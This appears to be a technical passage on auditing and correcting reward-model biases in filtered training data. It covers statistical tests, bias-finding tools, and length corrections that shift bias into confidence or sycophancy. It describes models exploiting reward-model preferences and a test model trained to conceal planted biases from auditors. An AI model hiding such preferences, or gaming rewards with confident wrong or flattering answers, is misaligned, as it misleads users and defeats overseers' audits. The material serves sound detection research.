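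Features are harder to remove cleanly than to add. He and colleagues had two language models grade rewrites from 1 to 10 for making the requested change and little else. With a plain instruction, additions averaged 9.4 and removals 8.0 or 8.4, depending on the grader. When the rewriter was first given the exact phrases that expressed the feature, removals averaged more than 9. Part of that gain may come from easier cases, since this procedure also skipped features that didn't clearly distinguish the two answers.

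This audit measures preferences only for features that someone chose to test, and it can't show how often the revisions differ in them.

### After filtering: kept and discarded revisions

The next audit compares the revisions the filter kept with those it discarded. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the average length of the discarded revisions from that of the kept ones, then averages the differences over all prompts. The same calculation works for the share of revisions with a list, a hedge or a refusal.

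Features often occur together, so a simple difference can point to the wrong one. Suppose that a pool contains 1,000 revisions, and the filter treats them as follows:

| Revisions | Number | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a list | 400 | 60% |
| Long, without a list | 100 | 60% |
| Short, with a list | 100 | 40% |
| Short, without a list | 400 | 40% |

The filter kept 56% of the revisions with lists and 44% of those without, but only because most of the lists were in long revisions, which it kept more often. Among revisions of similar length, lists made no difference.

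With more features, a regression does the same job. The developer fits

P(revision i passes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[aⱼ + b₁·lengthᵢ + b₂·listᵢ + b₃·qualityᵢ]))

where aⱼ is a constant for prompt j, so that easy prompts don't distort the comparison. The factor by which a list multiplies the odds of passing, for revisions of equal length and quality, is exp(b₂). In the table it would be 1 for lists and 2.25 for long answers. With only a few revisions per prompt, estimating a separate constant for each prompt exaggerates the effects. Statisticians avoid this with conditional logistic regression, which compares revisions to the same prompt without estimating the constants. For best-of-n, this becomes a formula for which revision wins:

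P(revision i wins) = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)], where s = b₁·length + b₂·list + b₃·quality

The quality rating has to come from a source other than the reward model, such as human reviewers or a check against a known answer. A language-model judge that also favors lists would make the reward model's bias look like a difference in quality.

Prompts whose revisions all passed or all failed contribute nothing to this comparison. A filter that drops most questions with short answers could therefore look neutral, so the developer should also count how many prompts of each kind were lost. The comparison also misses any habit that appears in every revision, because the kept and discarded groups both contain it. Finally, it shows only correlation. If the filter tends to keep revisions with lists, the reason may be some other, unmeasured difference. A matched-pair test can check whether the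 reward model responds to the list itself.

### After training: three fine-tuned models

To see what reaches the model, the developer can fine-tune three copies of the same starting model: one on the original answers, one on a random sample of the revisions and one on the kept revisions. The number of examples and the training settings should be the same for all three. Here is an invented result, in tokens:

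| Training data | Average length in the data | Average length of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 180 | 182 |
| Random sample of revisions | 230 | 233 |
| Kept revisions | 260 | 275 |

The reviser adds 50 tokens in the data and 51 in the models' answers, so its effect carried over almost exactly. The filter adds 30 tokens in the data and 42 in the models' answers, an increase of 40%. The model trained on the kept revisions also writes answers 15 tokens longer than those in its training data, which is amplification in the strict sense. The other two models exceed their data by 2 and 3 tokens, so about 12 of the 15 seem specific to the kept revisions.

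Without the middle row, the developer would see only a rise from 182 to 275 tokens and might attribute all 93 extra tokens to the reward model, even though more than half came from the reviser.

The two columns are comparable only if their prompts are of the same kind. The safest way to ensure this is to run the reviser and the filter on the test prompts as well and take the data lengths from those results, without training on them. Drawing the random sample from all the prompts measures the filter's whole effect, including the effect of dropping prompts, while drawing it from the surviving prompts isolates the filter's choice among revisions.

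A comparison by Liu and colleagues comes close to this design, although it used reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a Qwen model with an ordinary reward model and another with an edited version of that reward model, keeping the prompts, the starting model and the training schedule the same. Answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training with the ordinary reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. Nothing else differed, so the 46-word gap comes from the change in the reward model or from chance.

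The three-model comparison is expensive, and it can't show whether the added length is useful or whether the reviser learned to add it from an older reward model.

### Whether a gap is larger than the noise

In the invented example, the increase in the filter's effect from 30 to 42 tokens could be due to chance. Models trained on the same examples in a different order will differ a little, as will models trained on different random samples of revisions.

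Repeated training shows how large these differences are. Suppose three models, each trained on a new random sample, write answers that average 226, 233 and 240 tokens, and three models trained on the kept revisions average 266, 275 and 284. The standard deviations within the groups are 7 and 9, so the gap of 42 tokens has a standard error of √(7²/3 + 9²/3), or 6.6. With so few runs, a 95% confidence interval is about 2.8 standard errors either way, from 24 to 60 tokens. The filter has clearly made the answers longer, but the interval includes 30, so the developer can't conclude that training enlarged the filter's effect. With six runs of each kind and the same averages and spreads, the interval would shrink to about 10 tokens either way and exclude 30.

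The choice of test prompts adds further uncertainty. All the models should answer the same prompts so that the developer can calculate the difference between them on each prompt. A paired bootstrap draws a new set at random from these prompts, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average difference. After thousands of draws, the range covering the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

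He et al. measured how much retraining and the choice of test pairs affected their comparison of a bias-finding tool with GPT-4o. They trained the tool three times and tested it on the same 300 pairs of answers each time. Its success rate was 5.6, 6.8 and 6.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, so retraining made little difference. The bootstrap interval for each run extended almost 4 points either way, so the choice of test pairs mattered much more. In the copying experiments by Roe et al., by contrast, a trait's growth almost never recurred when they repeated the training from the start.

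Measuring a rare behavior takes many more test prompts than measuring a common one. Liu and colleagues tested each trained model on 100 prompts. Their judge found 74% of Qwen's answers needlessly wordy after training with the ordinary reward model and 58% after training with the edited one. Chance could move that difference by about 13 points, so the 16-point gap is probably real. The rates of flattery or unjustified agreement were 8% and 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

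### Explanations tested by editing

The audits so far can find only biases that someone thought to measure. RewardExplainer (He et al., September 2026) trains a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's choices. GPT-4o first looks at 4,825 pairs of answers and lists features that might explain why one answer in each pair scored higher. A smaller model, the explainer, learns from these lists.

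The explainer then proposes features for another 4,000 pairs. To test each proposal, a rewriter adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The researchers then train the explainer with direct preference optimization, favoring proposals that pass both tests.

The table shows how often the final explanations passed both tests on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. The ranges cover three versions of the explainer, which have 4 to 12 billion parameters.

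| Reward model | Earlier method with a fixed list of features | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

More than half of the explanations still failed, and some of the rest may have passed by luck, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. If an irrelevant edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, a quarter of irrelevant explanations would pass both tests. The researchers used random edits to judge the quality of their rewrites, but how often random edits pass the tests would be a more useful baseline.

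To find biases, He and colleagues applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human choice, because a feature that people also reward may be good. GPT-5.5 merged the remaining explanations into six biases: padding, formal or technical polish, repeating the user's details, adding adjacent topics, assertive wording, and precise statements of uncertainty. An example of the last is adding a remark about "roughly 80–90% confidence" to an answer that predicts "around 70% accuracy". If the reward model disagreed with people on a quarter of the 50 pairs, all six biases would have come from about a dozen disagreements.

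Most of the six biases are familiar, and the setup made them easier for the explainer to find. The instructions for GPT-4o listed length, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the training pairs came from datasets built around known biases. The results therefore show that the explainer can recognize familiar biases without being given a checklist at the time of use. It is harder to know whether it would have found the goblins. Testing it on a reward model with an unusual, planted bias could help answer that.

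### Patterns written as code

UNMASK, the pattern search by Ravuru and Srivastava, could look for differences between kept and discarded revisions. A language model reads small batches of texts without their labels and writes patterns as code. A second model checks each pattern's code against its description and its results on real texts, and sends faulty code back for repair. UNMASK then merges patterns that have similar descriptions and match nearly the same texts.

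In the validation stage, Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a pattern's uneven split between labels would be if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Testing hundreds of patterns at the usual 5% threshold would produce many false alarms, so the program applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With m tests, it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k patterns. If only one of 200 patterns is accepted, its p-value must be 0.00025 or less. Accepted patterns must pass again on the held-out texts, and their link with the label must be reasonably strong both times.

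The last step checks whether a model relies on the pattern. GPT-4o edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the model's prediction changes. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models, after training them to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine of ten patterns affected BERT's predictions, but only six affected RoBERTa's, although both were trained on the same examples.

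To audit a filter, the developer would label the revisions "kept" or "discarded" and replace the last step with a matched-pair test of the reward model. Ravuru and Srivastava didn't try this. All the revisions of one prompt would have to go into the same part of the data, since otherwise the held-out part isn't an independent check. Fisher's test, which treats every text as independent, would also have to be replaced with a test that compares revisions within each prompt.

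This search can find stock apologies, headings and often-repeated phrases. It will miss patterns too rare to appear in the batches given to the language model, and features that one line of code can't detect, such as accepting a user's false premise.

### Features inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognizable, such as bold text. Sun and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders for Llama 3.1 to find the features behind formatting bias. For each of their 500 matched pairs, they measured how much more active each feature was in the Markdown version than in the plain one. They then rescaled each feature's average difference, divided it by how much the difference varied between pairs, and selected the ten features with the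 highest ratios. A high ratio means that a feature responds to formatting strongly and consistently. Most of the top 100 features were in the network's second to fourth layers, where models tend to process surface details.

This method can locate a known bias but can't find an unknown one, because the feature must be chosen before the matched pairs are built. Liu and colleagues also choose their attributes in advance, and they use seven: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. They trained their own autoencoder so that a separate internal coordinate tracks each attribute. For a new set of answers, they rank the attributes by how closely the reward model's scores vary with each coordinate and by how much the scores change when they reduce the model's dependence on it. The ranking doesn't require anyone to judge which answers are better.

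With 100 pairs of answers, this method chose the same top attribute as with the full dataset 89% of the time, and with 200 pairs, 97%. In 30 of 35 tests, the attributes it selected included the one whose correction helped most. Four attributes chosen at random would be expected to include it in 20. But the coordinates are rough measures, with an average correlation of 0.55 with direct measurements of the attributes. A coordinate with that correlation accounts for about 30% of the variation in its attribute. Counting words is a simpler and more accurate way to measure length, so the coordinates are more useful for attributes that are hard to count.

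To find unlisted biases, an auditor would instead have to start with the features that raise the score most, read the answers that activate them and guess what they represent. The auditor would then have to confirm each guess with a matched-pair test.

### Comparing predictions before and after fine-tuning

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, published in August, look for biases in the trained model by comparing its word predictions with those of the model it started from. At every position in a text, a language model gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. Diff Mining calculates

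Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the starting model

for every token v. The default settings use 1,000 ordinary web texts and the first 30 positions of each. At every position, the program notes the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then counts how often each token made the list, and the auditor reads the most frequent ones. The method requires the logits of both models and a shared vocabulary of tokens, but no access to their internal activity.

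The most relevant test used a public copy of Anthropic's test model with planted reward-model biases. The copy had been trained further to conceal them. Kocher and colleagues count 52 such biases, and a single run found tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" was listed at 12.5% of positions, and one planted belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. "Kotlin", a programming language, matched a belief about Kotlin code.

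The results depended on the choice of texts. Color words appeared with multilingual texts and matched a belief about answers in Spanish, while "odds" appeared with school math problems and matched a belief about probabilities. The researchers knew all 52 biases when they made these matches. An auditor without the list could tell from "chocolate" that something about chocolate had changed, but would still have to find out what.

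A model fine-tuned on filtered revisions may differ from its starting point mostly in style, and Diff Mining can detect some changes of this kind. In a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, its top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", so the method could probably reveal a shift toward or away from hedging. It would be less useful for detecting changes in length, since no particular word marks a long answer. It can also mislead. When Kocher and colleagues examined models whose training had included ordinary web text, the top tokens often included pornographic words unrelated to what they had deliberately taught the models.

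To isolate the filter's effect, a developer could compare a model trained on the kept revisions with one trained on a random sample of the unfiltered revisions. Comparing the model trained on kept revisions with the starting model would mostly reveal the reviser's style.

If a change is too faint to notice in a model's answers, the developer can try to exaggerate it. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) attached a small trainable component to the starting model and trained it to imitate the suspect model on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The component is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learns mainly the strongest and most consistent one. They planted a preference for owls in one model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An automated auditor that wasn't told the topic identified the owl preference in 37% of its sessions with the suspect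 model and 70% with the exaggerated version. For Fanta, the rate rose from 33% to 100%.

Detection of the owl preference fell below 37% with other kinds of trainable component. Talaei and colleagues think their component did better partly because it acts on the model much as a prompt does, and they had planted the preferences with a prompt. The method may therefore work less well on a bias that comes from filtered data.

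### Confidence and refusals

Searches like these don't test whether an answer's confidence is justified. He et al. found that RM-Mistral-7B favored both assertive wording and answers that point out uncertainty or a false premise. With correctness labels, auditors can check whether each preference applies where it should.

Suppose that a pool contains 100 revisions of each of four kinds:

| Revisions | Share kept |
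|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 70% |
| Correct and hedged | 50% |
| Wrong and confident | 40% |
| Wrong and hedged | 20% |

The filter raises accuracy from 50% in the pool to 67% in the kept set, but it also favors confident wording by 20 points whether or not the answer is right. Of the 110 confident answers it keeps, 36% are wrong, compared with 29% of the 70 hedged ones. A model trained on this data would learn to sound more certain, even though the confident answers in it are slightly less accurate.

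The same design works for refusals if each request is labeled as safe or dangerous to answer. The developer compares the pass rates of refusals and helpful answers separately for safe and dangerous requests, and includes safe requests with alarming words, such as the question about killing mold. After training, the model should refuse safe requests no more often, and dangerous requests no less often, than the model trained on a random sample.

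Many questions have no known answer, so a judge must decide whether an answer's confidence is justified. Liu and colleagues use a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge. It checks each answer for sycophancy, unsupported confidence and unnecessary verbosity, and marks one of them only if it is "present and unwarranted". It therefore shouldn't mark down a long answer to a question that needs one, or a firm answer backed by good reasons. A separate prompt rates overall quality, so that a low opinion of the answer is less likely to influence these verdicts.

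The rule can miss overconfidence because the judge compares an answer's confidence only with the reasons in that answer, so a wrong answer with persuasive reasoning may pass. The instructions don't cover refusals, so a developer would have to add a fourth attribute for declining requests that the model could safely answer. The judge is also told to look mainly for too much of a feature. To find cases where the model should have refused or hedged, a developer would also have to ask the judge whether a feature is missing where it was warranted. The judge may share the reward model's biases, so people should label a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts.

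### What each audit needs

| Audit | Bias detected | Typical miss | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewrites of each answer | The reward model's preference for a named feature, in score units | Features that nobody tested; rewrites that change the substance | Answers, a rewriter and the reward model |
| Kept against discarded revisions | Features that the filter selects for within prompts | Habits present in every revision; prompts that dropped out | All revisions, their filter results and an independent quality rating |
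| Three fine-tuned models | How much the reviser and the filter each change the model | Features that nobody measured; small effects hidden by noise | Original answers, all revisions and several training runs |
| RewardExplainer | Features that appear to explain individual choices | Unfamiliar or rare biases | Scored pairs of answers, human choices and a rewriter |
| UNMASK | Surface patterns linked to passing the filter | Rare patterns and features that depend on meaning | Thousands of texts with labels, and a second part for retesting |
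| Sparse-autoencoder features | Where a named bias sits in the reward model, and which listed biases matter for a dataset | Biases outside the list | Access to the reward model's internal activity, and matched pairs or other measurements of each feature |
| Diff Mining | Words and topics that fine-tuning made more likely | Length, and the exact rule behind a word | Logits from two models with the same vocabulary, and varied texts |
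| Distill to Detect | A consistent preference too faint to notice in ordinary answers | Weaker changes alongside a dominant one | Both models' output probabilities, unrelated prompts and an auditor |
| Correctness and safety labels | Misplaced confidence and needless refusals | Errors on questions without a known answer | Right and wrong answers, safe and dangerous requests, and reliable labels |

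## Corrections, and biases that move instead of disappearing

A developer who has found a bias can retrain the reward model, edit it, or change how its scores are used to select revisions. All three can weaken the bias. But the features of an answer are linked, so reducing the reward for one can make the filter select more strongly for another, or remove good answers along with padded ones.

### Retraining the reward model

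The simplest way to stop a reward model from learning to prefer bold text and lists is to delete every training pair that contains them. Zhang and colleagues did this, which removed 57% of their pairs. Their reward model then barely favored either pattern, but it was less accurate in all four categories of RewardBench. They attribute the lower accuracy to the smaller dataset, though they didn't check this by deleting 57% of the pairs at random.

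Their alternative adapts ODIN, the correction that scores length and quality separately. The reward model gets two outputs, one for quality and one for the pattern, and during training their sum predicts which answer won. An extra term in the loss pulls the two outputs apart:

λ × ( |correlation of the quality output with the count| − correlation of the pattern output with the count )

The count is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Lowering this term makes the quality output unrelated to formatting and moves any preference for formatting into the pattern output. The developer then scores answers with the quality output alone. (The paper names the pattern output here, which is probably a slip.)

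Because fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, many training batches had none, and the correlations became unstable. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the extra term in batches without any.

| Training | Bold win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
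| Two outputs, without grouping | 56.0% | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two outputs, with grouping | 54.5% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

With grouping, the correction removed most of the preference for bold text and barely reduced accuracy. The same method reduced the win rate for lists from 92.5% to 54%. That may be too low, since people strongly preferred structured answers in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues. An overcorrection wouldn't show up in the accuracy figures, because Zhang and colleagues had removed the benchmark pairs in which only one answer used the pattern.

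Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models by fine-tuning them on new training pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. To make each new pair, they took an existing pair in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, kept the chosen answer as the winner, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length it fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features for which the original reward models had shown no excess preference. All the new pairs reject the answer with the added feature, so a reward model trained on them learns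 to score that feature lower. This helps only if the model had been scoring it too high.

### Editing a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues avoid retraining. The last layer of a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h, and the score is a weighted sum of them, w·h. To find the direction in h that corresponds to length, the researchers took the average h for long correct solutions, subtracted the average for short correct solutions to the same problems, and rescaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction p. For each new answer, they replace h with

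h′ = h − α(p·h)p

which changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). With α = 1, the edit removes everything that lies along p, and smaller values remove part of it.

The edit worked well for hedging. Before the edit, the reward models preferred plain wording almost regardless of correctness. Afterwards, each usually preferred the plain version of an answer when it had ranked the right and wrong answers correctly, and the hedged version when it hadn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging edit and fell to 69.3% after the length edit. But the statistical test for harm was lenient, because it only had to rule out a loss of 5 points, about the spread among the benchmark's top five reward models.

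Stated confidence was harder to correct. The test measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and the correctness of its choice. At full strength, the edit raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B and from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The last two had already matched confidence to correctness fairly well, and the edit removed some of the information about correctness. At half strength, their correlations were 0.33 and 0.35, respectively. A developer would therefore need answers labeled for correctness to choose the edit strength, α.

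The method failed to correct the reward models' bias toward agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues couldn't make the models accept fewer wrong suggestions without making them accept fewer correct ones or perform worse in some other way.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features, such as length or bold text, and hold each neuron's activity at its median. They compare this with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts a fixed penalty per character from the score. The other, published by Huang and others, fits a curve of score against length over all answers and subtracts the curve's value from each score.

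On RM-Bench, subtracting the curve raised FsfairX's accuracy from 50% to 80% on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% on easy pairs, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the total alone doesn't show that errors moved from hard pairs to easy ones.

Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to label data for preference training. With FsfairX and a Llama model, the per-character penalty shortened the trained model's answers by a fifth. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 49.7% to 46.9%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 44.0%. The neuron edit raised both win rates slightly, which the paper describes as avoiding the trade-off. But it changed average answer length by no more than 3% in all four combinations of reward model and language model,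 so it had little effect on the main symptom of length bias.

BiasReducer edits the weights w directly and can correct several features at once. Liu and colleagues strengthen each edit only while accuracy on ordinary comparisons stays within a set limit. On pairs where people had chosen the shorter, plainer answer, the edits increased agreement with people by 18 points on average. A reward model that simply gave long answers lower scores would also do well on those pairs. More convincingly, using the edited scores for best-of-n selection reduced both needless wordiness and sycophancy in the selected answers, at similar judged quality.

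### Constraining the selection

A developer can also leave the scores unchanged and restrict which revisions it chooses from. In the earlier example, the lengths of revisions of the same answer have a standard deviation of 60 tokens and a correlation of 0.4 with the score. Keeping the highest-scoring of 12 revisions makes the kept answers about 39 tokens longer than average.

To select within length bands, the developer sorts the 12 revisions by length, divides them into short, middle and long groups of four, picks one group at random and keeps its top scorer. The shift falls to about 6 tokens, because the developer now uses the scores only to choose between answers of similar length. The selection is also weaker, since each winner is the best of 4 revisions instead of 12. Its score is about 1 standard deviation above average, compared with 1.6 without bands.

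Subtracting a linear length effect from the scores, estimated among revisions of the same prompt, keeps all 12 revisions in the comparison. If the effect is close to linear, this removes the length shift, and the winner's original score is still about 1.5 standard deviations above average. Length bands are safer when the reward model favors length only up to a point.

If a feature is either present or absent in an answer, the developer can make it equally common in the kept and discarded revisions. In the earlier list example, 40 of 100 revisions contain a list, and the filter passes 28 with a list and 30 without. Moving 8 of those 28 at random to the discarded revisions leaves lists in 40% of each group. The developer should do this separately for each type of prompt. Otherwise, the correction might remove lists from instructions, where they help, and leave them in condolence messages.

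Matching overcorrects when the feature is partly a sign of quality. In the same example, careful human reviewers would have kept 44% lists, because lists made some answers clearer. The unmatched filter produces 48% and full matching produces 40%, each 4 points off. Dropping only 4 of the 28 would give 44%, but the developer would need human ratings to know that. Random dropping also removes useful and useless lists at the same rate. With length bands, a third of the kept answers come from the short group, even for questions where every short revision leaves out a necessary step.

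These methods control only the features that the developer names. Filtering by keyword, as OpenAI did with mentions of goblins, has the same limitation, because the rest of the playful style can stay in the data.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

*Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, describes an experiment in which a correction reduced length but made other behavior worse. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that often preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. They used

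reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models at each setting. They then asked the models 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of open-ended trivia questions, and had them state how likely each answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
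| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

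The models trained without a penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers think the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and that the reward model already favored confident wording. Writing more had been the easier way to get a high score, but the penalty made that less effective, so training increased confidence instead.

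Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The hedging explanation doesn't directly account for the extra wrong answers. The researchers didn't check whether the reward model gave the trained models' more confident answers higher scores at equal length. They also didn't check whether the penalty led to more refusals, which could also have lowered accuracy.

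The size of the fall is also uncertain. With λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, but it doesn't overlap the interval for λ = 0. With λ = 4, most of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment used one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Features other than confidence may change instead. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Miao and others in which models trained with a similar length penalty became too cautious and refused too often. The evidence is a set of examples, with no measured comparison to models trained without the penalty.

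The researchers also looked for a link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged each poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Favoring shorter replies could therefore favor sycophancy, although the length penalty didn't clearly increase it in the training experiment. When the researchers instead used a separate yes-or-no verdict to classify each model's view, they found no reliable link with length.

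### The same problem in best-of-n selection

A correction can also strengthen the selection of another feature when no training takes place. Suppose that a score is 0.4 times an answer's length plus 0.3 times its confidence plus unrelated factors. Length and confidence are both measured in standard deviations, and the score itself has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.3. Best-of-16 then gives these shifts, in standard deviations:

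| Score used | Length of the kept answers | Confidence of the kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | +0.55 | +0.32 |
| Length term removed | −0.17 | +0.56 |

The reward model's preference for confidence is the same in both rows. The preference for length had partly canceled it, because long answers were more often hedged. Subtracting the straight-line length effect described above would keep average length unchanged but still raise the confidence shift to about 0.51.

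*Reward Bias Substitution* re-tests and compares two published length corrections, the direction edit by Fein and colleagues and the curve subtraction by Huang and others. It uses real reward models, the setting closest to filtering revisions. Each of the five reward models from the earlier length tests picked the best of 64 answers per prompt, for 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 school math problems.

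When all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, curve subtraction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlations within prompts and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's picks to the original's after an adjustment for length.

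| Reward model | Correlation before | After curve subtraction | After direction edit | Win rate, curve subtraction | Win rate, direction edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
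| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The likely reason is that prompts needing long answers also tended to receive high scores. The curve included that difference between prompts, so it was too steep for answers to any one prompt. Subtracting it therefore made the reward models favor short answers. In the 60-token example with 16 revisions, the change for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B would turn a 9-token increase in length into a 24-token decrease.

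On the math problems, curve subtraction had the opposite effect. All five reward models ended up favoring longer solutions, and the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The direction edit reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation from 0.076 to 0.007. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but almost all of that gain came from DeBERTa, the weakest model.

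The direction edit did better overall, but the comparison wasn't entirely neutral. Three of the researchers had helped develop that method, and the team ran curve subtraction at a standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. The re-test shows that a length correction can appear to succeed and still fail, but it doesn't show that the bias moved to another feature, because the team didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers.

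### Why a fixed test set can miss the problem

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves in its first theorem that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a removed bias from one that has moved, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses an example with three quantities: length, a second unwanted feature (here, confidence) and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. The proof then considers four starting models, each optimized against both rewards with a KL penalty of strength β. Replacing the original reward with the corrected one changes the optimized model's averages as follows:

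change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −cov(length, quality) / β

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, and both covariances here come from the starting model's own answers. The fixed test set doesn't contain those answers, so its scores are identical in all four cases:

| Longer answers from the starting model are | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Result |
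|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, but equally confident | Unchanged | Higher | Bias removed |
| Worse and more confident | Lower | Higher | Improvement with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Lower | Slightly lower | Harmful substitution |
| Better, but equally confident | Unchanged | Lower | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the third row, which might be welcome, but this still counts as substitution because the paper's definition covers any change in another unwanted feature when quality doesn't improve. For confidence to rise, as it did in the length-penalty experiment, longer answers must be less confident, which we would expect if they contain more hedges.

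The second theorem shows that developers can tell the four results apart if they optimize one model with the original reward and another with the corrected one, then compare average quality and the average of each unwanted feature in the two models' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those averages define the results. In practice, though, true quality is hard to measure, and the comparison can't detect a shift in a feature that nobody tracked.

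The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using at least two different starting models. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting these biases, and none reported enough to show that a bias had disappeared without another feature shifting. Twelve reported that the optimized model gave better answers, but didn't report whether a stated list of other features had changed.

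### What carries over to filtered revisions

The warning about fixed test sets also applies to filters, because a correction's effect depends on how features are correlated in the candidate pool. If longer answers in the best-of-16 example were more confident instead of less, removing the length term would reduce the confidence shift from 0.69 to 0.56 standard deviations. The same correction to the same reward model can therefore make a filter favor confident answers more strongly in one pool and less strongly in another.

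A developer who filters revisions can check this without training a model. The pool of revisions already exists, so the developer can select from it once with the original scores and once with the corrected scores, then compare the two kept sets on length, confidence, agreement, refusals and quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes a similar shortcut for reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers from the starting model. That shortcut becomes unreliable when the optimized model favors answers that the starting model rarely writes. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it selects only from answers already in the pool.

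Rescaling the scores also matters less in filtering than in reinforcement learning. With a fixed KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as doubling β, but it doesn't change which sample best-of-n picks. A filter with a pass mark would need its mark halved too.

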